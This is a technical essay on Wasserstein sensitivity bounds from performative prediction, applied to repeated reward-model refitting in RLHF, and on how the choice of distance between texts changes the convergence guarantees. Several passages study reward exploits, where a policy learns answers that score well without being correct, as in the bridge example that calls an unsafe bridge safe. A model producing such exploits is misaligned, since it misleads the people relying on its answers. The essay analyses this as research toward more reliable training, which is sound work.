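# Choosing the ground metric for Wasserstein sensitivity over text and action outputs

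## What does a Wasserstein sensitivity bound say, and where does the distance between outputs enter?

A Wasserstein sensitivity bound is an assumption that limits how far a machine-learning model's future data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The shift is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The bound comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. For instance, drivers follow a traffic forecast onto the recommended road and congest it. Researchers use the bound to prove that a model will stop changing if its owners keep refitting it on fresh data.

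The same loop occurs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune language models. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model (the "policy") learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model only approximates human judgement, the policy also learns to produce reward exploits, which are outputs that score highly without having the quality the developers wanted to measure. A common remedy is to collect judgements on the policy's new outputs, refit the reward model on them, train the policy again, and repeat, though it is far from obvious that this process ever converges.

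Experiments have had mixed results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training on small open models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The refitted reward models came closer to the judge, but gains mostly tailed off after the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth under every design tested. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports a worse outcome in a simulated ten-dimensional task with a known true utility. The policy first approached the best action, then drifted away from it over 4,000 iterations of refitting. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. A theorem is attractive because a developer can't use either result to predict what a different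 reward model and policy would do.

### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) is the founding paper of the field, which dates from 2020. Its central object is the distribution map D, a function that takes a model's parameters θ and returns the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying the model. Deploying a reward model means training a policy against it. A data point z is then a prompt with one or two responses and a human judgement, and D(θ) is the distribution of these data points once the policy has finished training, so D includes the effect of the whole reinforcement-learning run.

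Repeated refitting is the rule

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the model with the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θ).

A model θ is stable if this rule leaves it unchanged, meaning θ = G(θ). Its owners can refit it on the data it has brought about and get the same model back.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With a fixed bias of μ and a feedback strength of ε, refitting settles on the parameter μ/(1 − ε), while the model with the lowest loss on its own data has the parameter μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are about 0.22 and 0.25. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes only the model's own data, but checking optimality requires comparing the model with every other model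 on the data each would produce. So a stable reward model is the best available fit to the outputs of its own policy, but it can still misjudge some of them and can be badly wrong about outputs the policy never writes.

The framework also assumes that D(θ) depends only on θ, not on any model deployed earlier. Reward-model pipelines only partly satisfy this assumption. Wolf and colleagues compared starting every round's policy from the same checkpoint, which satisfies it, with continuing from the previous round's policy, which makes the outputs depend on the whole history. They got by far the best results by pooling preference data from all rounds, whereas repeated refitting, as the theorem defines it, uses only the newest batch. By the fourth round of pooling, the new batch is a quarter of the data, which by itself slows the reward model's change from round to round.

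### Moving probability between texts

To say that D(θ) changes only a little, one needs a distance between distributions, and the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) builds it from a distance between single outputs. That underlying distance d(z, z′) is the ground metric. A transport plan specifies how much probability travels from each output to each other output, and

W1(P, Q) = the smallest average of d(z, z′) that any plan for turning P into Q achieves.

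Suppose an assistant answers a question about an old bridge with one of three texts, and refitting the reward model changes how often the assistant gives each one.

| Text | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A: "the bridge is safe" | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B: "the bridge is unsafe" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C: "it will hold" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the ground metric is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, then A and B are 1 apart, and C is 4 away from both. Of the 0.3 probability that must move from A, 0.2 goes to B and 0.1 to C, so W1 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6.

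The distance can instead reflect what a driver does after reading each text. The driver crosses after reading A or C but not B, so we set the distance between A and C to 1 and the distance from B to either of them to 8 (the numbers are arbitrary). The two distributions are the same as before, but W1 is now 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. If every pair of different texts is at distance 1, W1 is 0.3, which equals the total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

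W1 has a second formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual form, and the convergence proof runs on it. Call a function f of single outputs 1-Lipschitz if it never changes faster than the ground metric, that is, if |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′) for all pairs. Then

W1(P, Q) = the largest difference between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

In the bridge example with the word-edit metric, the function that assigns A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 4 attains the maximum. Its average rises from 0.9 to 1.5, a difference of 0.6. With the driver's metric, the function that assigns them 0, 8 and 1 attains the maximum, and its average rises from 1.0 to 2.7, a difference of 1.7.

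The driver's function is not 1-Lipschitz under word edits, because A and B are one word apart and their values differ by 8. It is 8-Lipschitz, so the word-edit distance guarantees only that its average changes by at most 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, nearly three times the true change. Choosing a ground metric therefore means choosing which functions count as smooth. If W1 under word edits is small, the average of any function that varies slowly with wording changes little. The bound is much looser for a property like "tells people the bridge is safe", because one word can flip it.

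### The convergence theorem and the step that uses the metric

Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The constant ε is the largest shift in the data, in units of the ground metric, per unit of change in the parameters. When each model brings about just one output, W1 is the distance between the two outputs, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, note, and ε-sensitivity reduces to ordinary Lipschitz continuity. The standard example is a bank whose loan applicants adjust their features from x to x − εθ to please a linear credit model. Two models θ and θ′ send the same applicant to points ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. As this holds for every applicant, probability never has to travel further than that. (A map that jumps has no finite ε at all.)

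The theorem needs two more constants, both of which describe the loss. Loss smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to θ, can change per unit of ground-metric distance between two outputs. Strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward in θ. Given these, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, refitting any two models once multiplies the distance between them by at most ρ = εβ/γ, so repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model at a linear rate. At ρ = 0.5, cutting the distance to that model a thousandfold takes at most 10 rounds. This bound rises to 66 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99. After four rounds, the length of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, up to two thirds of the initial distance could remain at ρ = 0.9.

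The proof is short. Take two models θ and θ′, and let u and v be the refits on D(θ) and D(θ′).

1. On D(θ), the model u has the lowest average loss. The loss curves upward at rate γ or more, so at v it must still be climbing in the direction away from u, with a slope of at least γ‖u − v‖.
2. On D(θ′), the model v has the lowest average loss. There the slope at v in that same direction is zero or negative.
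3. Swapping one data distribution for the other therefore changes the average slope at v by at least γ‖u − v‖. **This is where the ground metric comes in.** The slope on a single output z is a function of z, and by loss smoothness it changes by at most β per unit of distance between outputs. The dual form then caps the change in its average at β times W1, which ε-sensitivity caps at βε‖θ − θ′‖.
4. So γ‖u − v‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem.

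Every other step takes place in the space of parameters. The metric matters only through the smoothness of one particular family of functions, the loss gradients, and a different metric would alter both β and ε. (In the paper β also limits how fast the gradient changes with θ, but the proof for full refitting never uses that half.)

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs all of its assumptions, including ε < γ/β. Suppose the loss is the squared error (y − θ)² and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, so that refitting replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5 and θ starts at 0, refitting gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. If ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, refitting can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Anagnostides and colleagues add that more sophisticated algorithms help little. Once ρ exceeds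 1 by a small margin, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, and nobody expects an efficient method for that.

These are worst cases, and a particular system can settle without meeting the condition. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tested a variant that takes a single gradient step per round, for which the theory requires a smaller ε. None of the values they tried met that requirement, yet the procedure converged for the small ones and diverged for the large ones. Failing to meet the condition is therefore weak evidence that refitting will diverge.

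### From real vectors to text

Perdomo and colleagues treat z as a list of real numbers, consisting of features and an outcome, and measure distance with the Euclidean norm. This is a workable default for a bank's data, but it isn't neutral. They rescaled every feature to unit variance before running their simulation, and that choice determines how one extra credit line compares with heavier use of the existing ones. Later theory keeps the Euclidean norm or stays close to it. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the contraction argument to general norms, but their argument still assumes that the data are vectors.

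Text has no such default. The token numbers that encode a response don't provide one, because the vocabulary is numbered arbitrarily and two neighbouring numbers may stand for unrelated words. Actions are no easier, since one stray space can change a shell command from deleting a temporary folder to deleting the disk. A data point for a reward model also includes the judge's verdict, so the metric has to set the distance between "preferred" and "rejected" for the same response. Until someone makes these choices, "the distribution map is ε-sensitive" has no definite meaning for a language model.

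Recent work nonetheless applies the framework to language models, mostly by keeping the part that learns small. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) restates the original assumptions for data in Euclidean space, then studies a router that decides whether a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model should answer a question in a fast or a slow mode. The router picks a mode for each of five candidate answers, and the mode of the best-scoring answer becomes its next training label. The router is a logistic regression on five features with a penalty on large weights, so its loss is strongly convex. Feedback was weak near the stable point, where a small change in the deployed router moved the next refit by at most about 7 per cent as much. Even so, the paper's bound on the remaining distance did not fall below one thousandth until round 55. A bound that covers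 the worst pair of models can be much looser than one that only has to hold near the stable point.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the smallness condition and puts a structural assumption in its place. Suppose the average outcome for an item x is s(x) + b·h(x). Here h(x) is the deployed model's prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is a "stable signal" that owes nothing to the model. Hardt's example is a video platform, where s is the quality of a video and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently. With squared loss and a penalty δ on large predictions, each refit gives

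fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ),

which converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. However strong the feedback, a large enough penalty tames it, and the limit is a rescaled copy of s. The ranking of the videos survives while the absolute numbers do not. No distance between items appears anywhere, and deployment may change how often each item occurs in any way at all, as long as none drops out entirely.

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and their predecessors' output. If a fraction λ of each round's data is synthetic, each round multiplies the gap to the real distribution by λ, so with 90 per cent synthetic data, about a third of the gap remains after ten rounds. If developers keep all old data in the pool, convergence slows to a power law. With the same 10 per cent of fresh text per round, the total number of rounds must then grow roughly a thousandfold to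 halve the gap.

In Hardt's terms, reward models are an unusual case because b = 0 if judges give a response the same verdict whichever reward model led to it. A reward model flexible enough to fit every output separately, with unlimited data, would match the judges after one refit, however far the policy's outputs had moved. Real reward models have limited capacity and are trained on a tiny sample of possible texts. A shift in the outputs therefore changes which errors remain after fitting, and optimizing the policy pushes its outputs toward those errors. This agrees with the finding of Gauthier and colleagues that larger reward models were less affected. A sensitivity bound for reward models is therefore mainly about how far the policy's outputs move, and hence about the distance between texts.

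The remaining obstacle is the requirement that the loss be strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, count this requirement, together with weak feedback, among the conditions that severely limit where the classical theorem applies, and the loss of a deep reward model is far from meeting it. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but a neural network's loss normally has many, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters without changing the function or the loss. G(θ) is then no longer a single model, and the minimum a refit reaches depends on the starting point of training and on chance. A heavy enough penalty on the weights would restore a single minimum, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the meaningful stable models along with the bad ones.

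Gauthier and colleagues assume strong convexity, which they concede fails globally for overparameterised neural reward models. In their language-model test, they froze the body of the reward model and trained only its classification head. The assumption holds for a linear head with a regularised logistic loss, but the frozen layers then determine which responses the reward model can distinguish. If an exploit and an honest answer produce the same frozen features, they get the same score at every θ, so refitting the head cannot separate them.

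## Does changing the ground metric change the convergence guarantee?

Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't affect the guarantee, but changing some distances relative to others can affect it greatly. The same system, refitted in the same way, may easily meet the condition ρ < 1 under one ground metric and have a ρ of about 100 under another.

The first half of this answer is a little surprising, because other users of Wasserstein distances put so much weight on the metric. In *Ground Metric Learning*, Cuturi and Avis (2011) describe the metric as the distance's only parameter and argue that the distance is useful only if that parameter is chosen carefully. *Ground Metric Learning on Graphs* (2019) attributes nearly all of the resulting geometry to the metric. But in their applications the distance is the final result, such as a measure of how similar two images are. The convergence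 theorem uses the distance only as an intermediate step, and its conclusion contains no distance between outputs.

### Why the scale cancels

The metric enters the theorem twice, because the distance between outputs is in the numerator of ε and in the denominator of β. Suppose someone multiplies every distance by c. Each transport plan then costs c times as much and the cheapest plan stays the cheapest, so W1 also grows by the factor c. (*Unsupervised Ground Metric Learning* (2025) notes that this follows at once from the definition.) Hence ε becomes cε. The gradients themselves have not changed, but the same differences now stretch over distances c times as long, so β becomes β/c. The curvature γ concerns only θ and stays put. Therefore

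ρ = (cε)(β/c)/γ = εβ/γ.

The same cancellation occurs when multiplying kilometres per hour by litres per kilometre to get litres per hour. The result is the same if both rates use miles instead.

The cancellation holds only if β measures just how the loss gradient changes with the outputs. The joint constant that Perdomo and colleagues define also bounds how the gradient changes with θ, which rescaling the outputs does not affect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) separates the two bounds as β_z and β_θ, and only β_z appears in its contraction factor. With the joint constant, the theorem appears to depend on units. The joint β can never be smaller than γ, because β is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes with θ and γ is a lower bound. The condition ε < γ/β therefore rules out every ε of 1 or more, and measuring the outputs in smaller units can push any positive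 ε above 1.

The difference may be modest in practice. For the credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues give 2 as the part of β that concerns the data. The other part is roughly 2.55 for ten features of unit variance, before any applicants adjust their features. Separating the two parts raises the largest permitted ε from about 0.021 to 0.027. Only the smallest of the four values they tried (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000) falls below either limit.

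Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, were early in replacing the Euclidean norm on the data with an arbitrary metric, so their results apply to text once someone picks a metric. Their interpretation of ρ also shows why it doesn't depend on the metric's units. They compare two averages of the loss gradient at the current model, one over the data that this model induces and one over the data that the stable model induces. For a loss without a separate penalty term, the two averages differ by at most a fraction ρ of the second one's length. Their directions are therefore at most 30 degrees apart at ρ = 0.5 and at most 82 degrees apart at ρ = 0.99. These angles are between directions in parameter space, so they don't depend on how distance between texts is measured.

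Multiplying all distances by a common factor doesn't change the required sample sizes either. In the bounds of Drusvyatskiy and Xiao for stochastic gradient methods, ε and β again occur only through ρ. The finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a number of samples per round proportional to 1/(εδ)^m, where δ is the accuracy wanted in θ and m is the number of coordinates of a data point. Here ε appears without β, but the hidden constants depend on how widely the data are spread in the same units, so the common factor still cancels.

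The exponent m does not cancel. With ten coordinates (m = 10), halving δ multiplies the required samples by about a thousand, and text has no obvious m. The requirement grows this quickly because the whole distribution has to be estimated closely in W1. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) estimate only the average gradient, and the number of samples they need per deployment does not grow with the dimension of the data.

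The scaling argument also covers the distance between the stable model and the model with the lowest loss on its own data (the "optimal" model). Perdomo and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 4.3, that

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the largest change in the loss itself, rather than its gradient, per unit of distance between outputs. Multiplying distances by c turns L into L/c and ε into cε, which again leaves the bound alone.

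Their biased coin shows it in numbers. With a fixed bias of 0.2, feedback of strength 0.1 and θ between 0 and 1, the constants are ε = 0.1, L = 2 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.2. If one multiplies all distances by 100, ε becomes 10, L becomes 0.02, and the bound is still 0.2. (The real gap, between 0.22 and 0.25, is about 0.03, so the bound is safe but loose.)

### An honest answer and an exploit

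Suppose a driver asks an assistant whether a bridge is safe, and the assistant has two possible 200-word answers. Answer a is honest and says that the bridge is unsafe. Answer b is an exploit, identical except that it says "safe". Both have a confident tone, and the reward model's only parameter, θ, is the reward for that tone, so both answers earn θ.

The corrected labels, y(a) = 1 and y(b) = 0, come from judges who have looked up the bridge's load limit. The loss is (θ − y)²/2, which has curvature γ = 1. Suppose that raising θ by 0.1 moves 0.4 of the probability from a to b, because a policy that pursues the tone more strongly finds the exploit more often. This shift is an assumption of the example, and a real training run may not respond so regularly.

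Refitting is easy to work out here. The value of θ with the lowest average loss is the average label, which is the share of honest answers. Raising the deployed θ by 0.1 lowers that share by 0.4, so each refit multiplies a small deviation by 4 and reverses its sign. If the share of honest answers is one half at θ = 0.5, then 0.5 is a stable model, but refitting won't find it. Starting from 0.51, the successive values are 0.46, 0.66, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. When θ is 1 the policy writes only exploits, the refit drops θ to 0, the policy returns to honest answers, and the next refit restores θ to 1. (The stable model would be no triumph either, since half of the answers would still be exploits.)

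We compare three ground metrics. Edit distance measures the share of words that differ between two texts. Embedding distance compares the vectors that a neural network assigns to the texts, and behavioural distance compares what happens when the driver acts on them. The values for embedding and behavioural distance are illustrative.

| Ground metric | d(a, b) | ε, at least | β, at least | εβ/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
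| Edit | 0.005 | 0.02 | 200 | 4 |
| Embedding | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The entries follow from the definitions. A change of 0.1 in θ moves 0.4 of the probability over the distance d(a, b), so ε must be at least 4·d(a, b). The loss gradient is θ − y, which differs by exactly 1 between a and b at every θ, so β must be at least 1/d(a, b). Both are lower limits because ε and β describe worst cases, and a larger set of outputs or models could raise them. When the two limits are multiplied, d(a, b) cancels, leaving 4, the true factor by which refitting amplifies errors.

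With only two outputs, any metric is a rescaled version of any other, so the choice of metric cannot affect the convergence guarantee, even though the distance between the exploit and the honest answer varies by a factor of 200 across the three metrics. A developer who reports a sensitivity of 0.02 under edit distance might think the system is very stable, but they can't judge stability from the sensitivity without its β.

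Some remedies work equally well under every metric. Lee and Zrnic study the case where a fraction α of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't influence. That part stays the same when θ changes, so the contraction factor becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the bridge example, refitting would converge once more than three quarters of the training data came from a fixed set with labels for both answers.

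### What a paraphrase does to the bound

Adding a third output is enough to make the choice of metric matter. Let c be a paraphrase of a that keeps the same warning. Its edit distance from a is 0.6, and the judges give it the same label as a, which is 1. Suppose also that the policy no longer shifts towards the exploit, so answer b has probability 0.01 whatever θ is. Raising θ by 0.1 now moves 0.1 of the probability from a to c.

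This movement doesn't affect refitting. The average label is 0.99 for every deployed model, so every refit returns θ = 0.99 and the true contraction factor is zero. Under edit distance, however, a 0.1 change in θ moves 0.1 of the probability over a distance of 0.6, so ε = 0.6. The smoothness constant is still 200, because a and b are still one word apart and have different labels. The theorem's factor is then ρ = 0.6 × 200 = 120.

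Other metrics lead to very different results for the same system. The table includes the metric under which any two distinct outputs are 1 apart, and an embedding distance under which the paraphrase is 0.1 from a and 0.3 from b.

| Ground metric | d(a, b) | d(a, c) | ε | β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 200 | 120 |
| All distinct outputs 1 apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
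| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rescaling the metric cannot fix the first row, because the two constants now come from different pairs of outputs. One reflects probability moving between a and c, which are far apart in edit distance. The other, β, reflects the change in gradient between a and b, which are very close. The theorem multiplies the longest distance by the steepest gradient change, even though no probability moves that far across a change that steep. In the example with two outputs, the product was exact because the same pair determined both constants.

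The bound also depends on outputs whose probabilities do not change, because Perdomo and colleagues compute β over all outputs that occur under at least one model. If b never occurred, only a and c would remain, their gradients would be equal, and β and ρ would both be zero. The exploit b therefore raises the bound from 0 to 120 even if it appears in only one of every hundred answers and its frequency never changes. If the policy instead moves 0.4 of the probability to b and 0.1 to c, edit distance gives ρ = 124, while the true factor is 4.

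A developer who relied on the figure of 120 could waste a lot of effort. Reducing it below 1 by adding fixed data, as in the setting of Lee and Zrnic, would require more than 99 per cent of the training set to be fixed, even though the system settles after one refit without it.

The same thing happens with ordinary vectors. In the credit simulation, applicants can change only three of the ten features: their use of existing credit lines, the number of open lines and the number of real-estate loans. If we keep the same loss but give age more weight in the metric, ε stays the same because applicants can't change their age. β can only stay the same or fall, because applicants of different ages are now further apart. A metric suits the theorem when it assigns large distances to outputs whose gradients differ and small distances to outputs that vary with little effect on the gradient.

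### The smallest product any metric can give

One can take this idea to its limit and build the distance from the gradients themselves. Define the loss-induced distance as

d*(z, z′) = the largest value, over all θ, of ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. No other ground metric gives a smaller product εβ. The argument takes three steps.

1. Let d be any metric with a finite smoothness constant β. By the definition of β, the gradients at z and z′ differ by at most β·d(z, z′) at every θ. So d*(z, z′) ≤ β·d(z, z′) for every pair.
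2. Take the cheapest plan under d for turning D(θ) into D(θ′). Its cost under d* is at most β times its cost under d. The cheapest plan under d* costs no more than that, so W1 under d* is at most β times W1 under d. Dividing by ‖θ − θ′‖ shows that the sensitivity under d*, written ε*, is at most εβ.
3. Under d* itself, the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so β* ≤ 1. Hence ε*β* ≤ εβ.

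In the bridge example, the gradients differ by the difference in labels, so d*(a, b) = 1 and d*(a, c) = 0. This coincides with the behavioural distance in the table, but only because the judges' labels happened to track what the driver would do. Had the judges missed the exploit and labelled it 1 as well, d* would have put it at distance zero from the honest answer. (Strictly speaking, a metric may not assign distance zero to two different outputs. W1 tolerates it if one treats such outputs as a single output.)

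The loss-induced distance also determines how far apart "preferred" and "rejected" should be. Suppose a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ, and learns from pairwise comparisons with the usual logistic loss. Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. Then the loss is ℓ = log(1 + exp(−θ·Δ)), and reversing the judge's verdict changes its gradient by a vector of length ‖Δ‖, whatever θ is. The distance between the two verdicts is therefore ‖Δ‖. It is close to zero when the two responses have nearly the same features, because either verdict then has little effect on training.

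*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (2019) already defines this distance, but uses it to choose a small subset of training data whose weighted gradients approximate the gradient on the full set. For several convex problems, including linear and logistic regression, the paper gives efficient bounds on the gradient differences, and one can compute upper bounds in advance if θ stays within a bounded region. If θ can grow without limit, so can the gradient difference between two outputs under squared loss, and d* may be infinite. The paper treats deep networks separately, so d* can be defined for a full reward model but is harder to calculate.

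Even d* can overstate the feedback. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao isolate the inequality that the proof relies on, which is that the change in the average gradient is at most β times W1. That change does not depend on the ground metric, and the bound can exceed it under every metric, because movements in opposite directions add up in W1 but cancel in an average.

Suppose a half-right answer has the label 0.5, and raising θ by 0.1 moves 0.4 of the probability from it, 0.2 to an answer labelled 1 and 0.2 to one labelled 0. The average label is unchanged, so the shift doesn't change the result of refitting. Under d*, 0.4 of the probability moves a distance of 0.5, so ε = 2 and ρ = 2. So although a value of ρ above 1 under d* shows that no metric will satisfy the theorem's condition, it doesn't show that refitting diverges.

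The best metric for convergence also need not be the best one for Theorem 4.3, which uses L in place of β. For example, the loss might include a penalty on answer length that does not depend on θ. The penalty drops out of every gradient, so d* still places a long and a short paraphrase at distance zero, and the difference in length has no effect on refitting. It does affect which model is optimal, since steering the policy towards short answers would lower the loss on the data it induces. A bound on the gap between the model that refitting converges to and the optimal model must therefore include that difference. The same three steps, with losses in place of gradients, show that the largest loss difference between two outputs is the distance that minimises Lε. A developer can use one metric for the convergence bound and another for the gap, as long as each bound takes both of its constants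 from a single metric.

### Constants from different metrics

There are good reasons to measure movement with something other than d*. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a firm's power over the people on its platform as the largest average distance by which it can move their data. They point out that the metric determines how much weight each change of features receives. On a video platform, a metric based on production cost would suit a study of the burden on creators, while one that reflects harm to viewers might be more appropriate for studying the effect on viewers. The same change to a video could be large under one metric and trivial under the other, and neither metric has to resemble the gradients of the platform's loss.

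The convergence guarantee may not hold if ε is measured in one metric and β in another. This mistake is easy to make with language models. Someone might take ε from the edit distance between old and new outputs, because it is simple to compute from logs, but take β from an analysis of the reward model in terms of what the language model's outputs do.

In the example with only a and b, combining the edit-distance ε of 0.02 with the behavioural β of 1 gives ρ = 0.02. A developer would conclude that each refit removes 98 per cent of the remaining error, but it actually multiplies a small error by four. The opposite mixture, with ε = 4 and β = 200, gives ρ = 800, which is also meaningless.

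The standard notation makes mismatched metrics easy to miss, because the symbols ε and β don't show which distance they belong to. Farina and Perdomo list the smoothness of the loss and the sensitivity of the distribution map as separate assumptions, but both use the Euclidean norm, so the constants match. If someone replaces the norm with a distance between texts in one assumption, they have to change the other too. Hardt and colleagues make this link explicit by defining a firm's power and the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the same metric. They show that a firm that fits past data instead of steering people loses at most four times the product of the two.

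A bound in one metric can be converted to a bound in another by multiplying it by the largest ratio of the second metric to the first. Hardt and colleagues do this in a model where people change their features to win a favourable decision from a firm. The first metric measures the cost of a change, and the second measures the distance that interests the observer. Let K be the largest ratio of the second to the first. A person who gains at most g from a favourable decision will accept a cost of at most g, and so will move at most K·g from where they started. Any two points within that person's reach are at most 2K·g apart, so the firm's power is at most 2K·g.

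The same reasoning applies to refitting, so a sensitivity of ε under one metric implies a sensitivity of at most Kε under the other. Going from edit to behavioural distance in the bridge example, K is 1/0.005 = 200, and the corrected product is 200 × 0.02 × 1 = 4, as it should be. With the paraphrase included, K is still 200 and the edit-distance sensitivity is 0.6, so the converted bound is 120 again, although measuring the behavioural sensitivity directly would have given zero.

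## Which distances between texts are available, and what does each treat as close?

Four kinds of distance between texts are widely available: the 0–1 distance, edit distance, word mover's distance and the distance between sentence embeddings. None of them reliably places a reversed statement further away than a faithful paraphrase. The 0–1 distance puts both equally far away, while edit distance and word mover's distance usually put the reversal closer. Embeddings do better, but they still get between a fifth and a third of controlled comparisons wrong, and far more when the paraphrase shares few words with the original. (Comparing texts by their effects is a separate approach, which requires someone to act on the text or run it.)

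This order matters for the convergence guarantee. In the bridge example with a paraphrase, the bound ρ was the distance from the honest answer to its paraphrase divided by the distance from the honest answer to the exploit. Under edit distance this ratio was 120, and the guarantee requires it to be less than 1. The same ratio puts all the distances below on a common scale.

### Three sentences and three axioms

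The test sentences come from Cao's *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), which pairs a headline with a paraphrase and a simple negation.

- Original: "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity"
- Paraphrase: "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity"
- Negation: "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity"

Human judges gave the original and the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96 out of 1.

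A distance is a metric if it satisfies three axioms. First, it is zero between a text and itself and positive between any two different texts. Second, it is the same in both directions. Third, it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two texts is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A distance that meets all these conditions except that it is zero for some pairs of different texts is a pseudometric.

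The contraction proof does not need the triangle inequality, because its step from single outputs to distributions works for any cost function. But W1 satisfies the triangle inequality only if the ground distance does. Without it, a developer who measured the shift between each version of a model and the next could not add those shifts to bound the shift from the first version to the last.

### The 0–1 distance and edit distance

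The 0–1 distance, under which any two different texts are 1 apart, satisfies all three axioms. The negation and the paraphrase are both at distance 1 from the original, so the ratio is 1, and correcting a typo counts as much as reversing a conclusion.

Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) can be counted in words, as in the bridge example. The negation is then 1 edit from the original, and the paraphrase is 3 edits away because "DNA" becomes "study", "help" becomes "boost" and "against" is new. The distance was originally defined over characters, which gives 4 and 18 edits. Edit distance is a metric because every edit can be reversed and one series of edits can follow another.

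The ratio here is only 3 because the sentences are short. Inserting "not" takes one edit in a text of any length, but a thorough paraphrase takes more edits as the text gets longer, which is why the 200-word answers about the bridge reached 120.

People often divide edit distance by text length to make long and short texts comparable. If all texts have the same length, as in the bridge example, this only changes the units. If lengths vary, it can break the triangle inequality. For example, dividing by the length of the longer text in each pair puts "it is" and "is it" at distance 1, because they differ by 2 edits out of 2 words. But each is one edit from the three-word text "is it is", so the distances through that text add up to only 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

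*The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) shows that a different normalization does give a metric. It divides the number of edits by the number of steps in the whole editing path, including steps that keep a word, and takes the path with the smallest quotient. One can turn "it is" into "is it" by inserting "is", keeping "it" and deleting "is", which is 2 edits in 3 steps, so the direct distance falls to 2/3 and the detour is no longer shorter. Both normalizations give the headlines the same distances, 1/8 for the negation and 3/8 for the paraphrase. The change may matter little in practice, because the *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) describes violations of the triangle inequality as infrequent when texts have similar lengths.

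### Word mover's distance

Edit distance does not treat a synonym as a closer replacement for a word than an unrelated word. In *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) proposed word mover's distance to fix this. It represents a text as a distribution over its words, weighted by frequency, and each word as a vector that a neural network has learned from the contexts in which the word appears. The distance between two texts is the W1 between their word distributions, so using it as a ground metric nests one transport problem inside another.

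"From Word Embeddings to Document Distances" compares "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" with "The President greets the press in Chicago", which share no content words. Moving each of the four content words to its near equivalent adds 0.45, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18, for a total distance of 1.07. A sentence about a band giving a concert in Japan is 1.63 away from the sentence about the President. A count of shared content words would put both sentences equally far from it.

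The method handles negation badly. Before comparing two texts, Kusner and colleagues delete stop words (common words such as "the" and "to"), and the standard list they used includes "not". The polar bear headline and its negation then contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero. The paraphrase is at a positive distance from the headline, so the ratio of the paraphrase's distance to the negation's is infinite.

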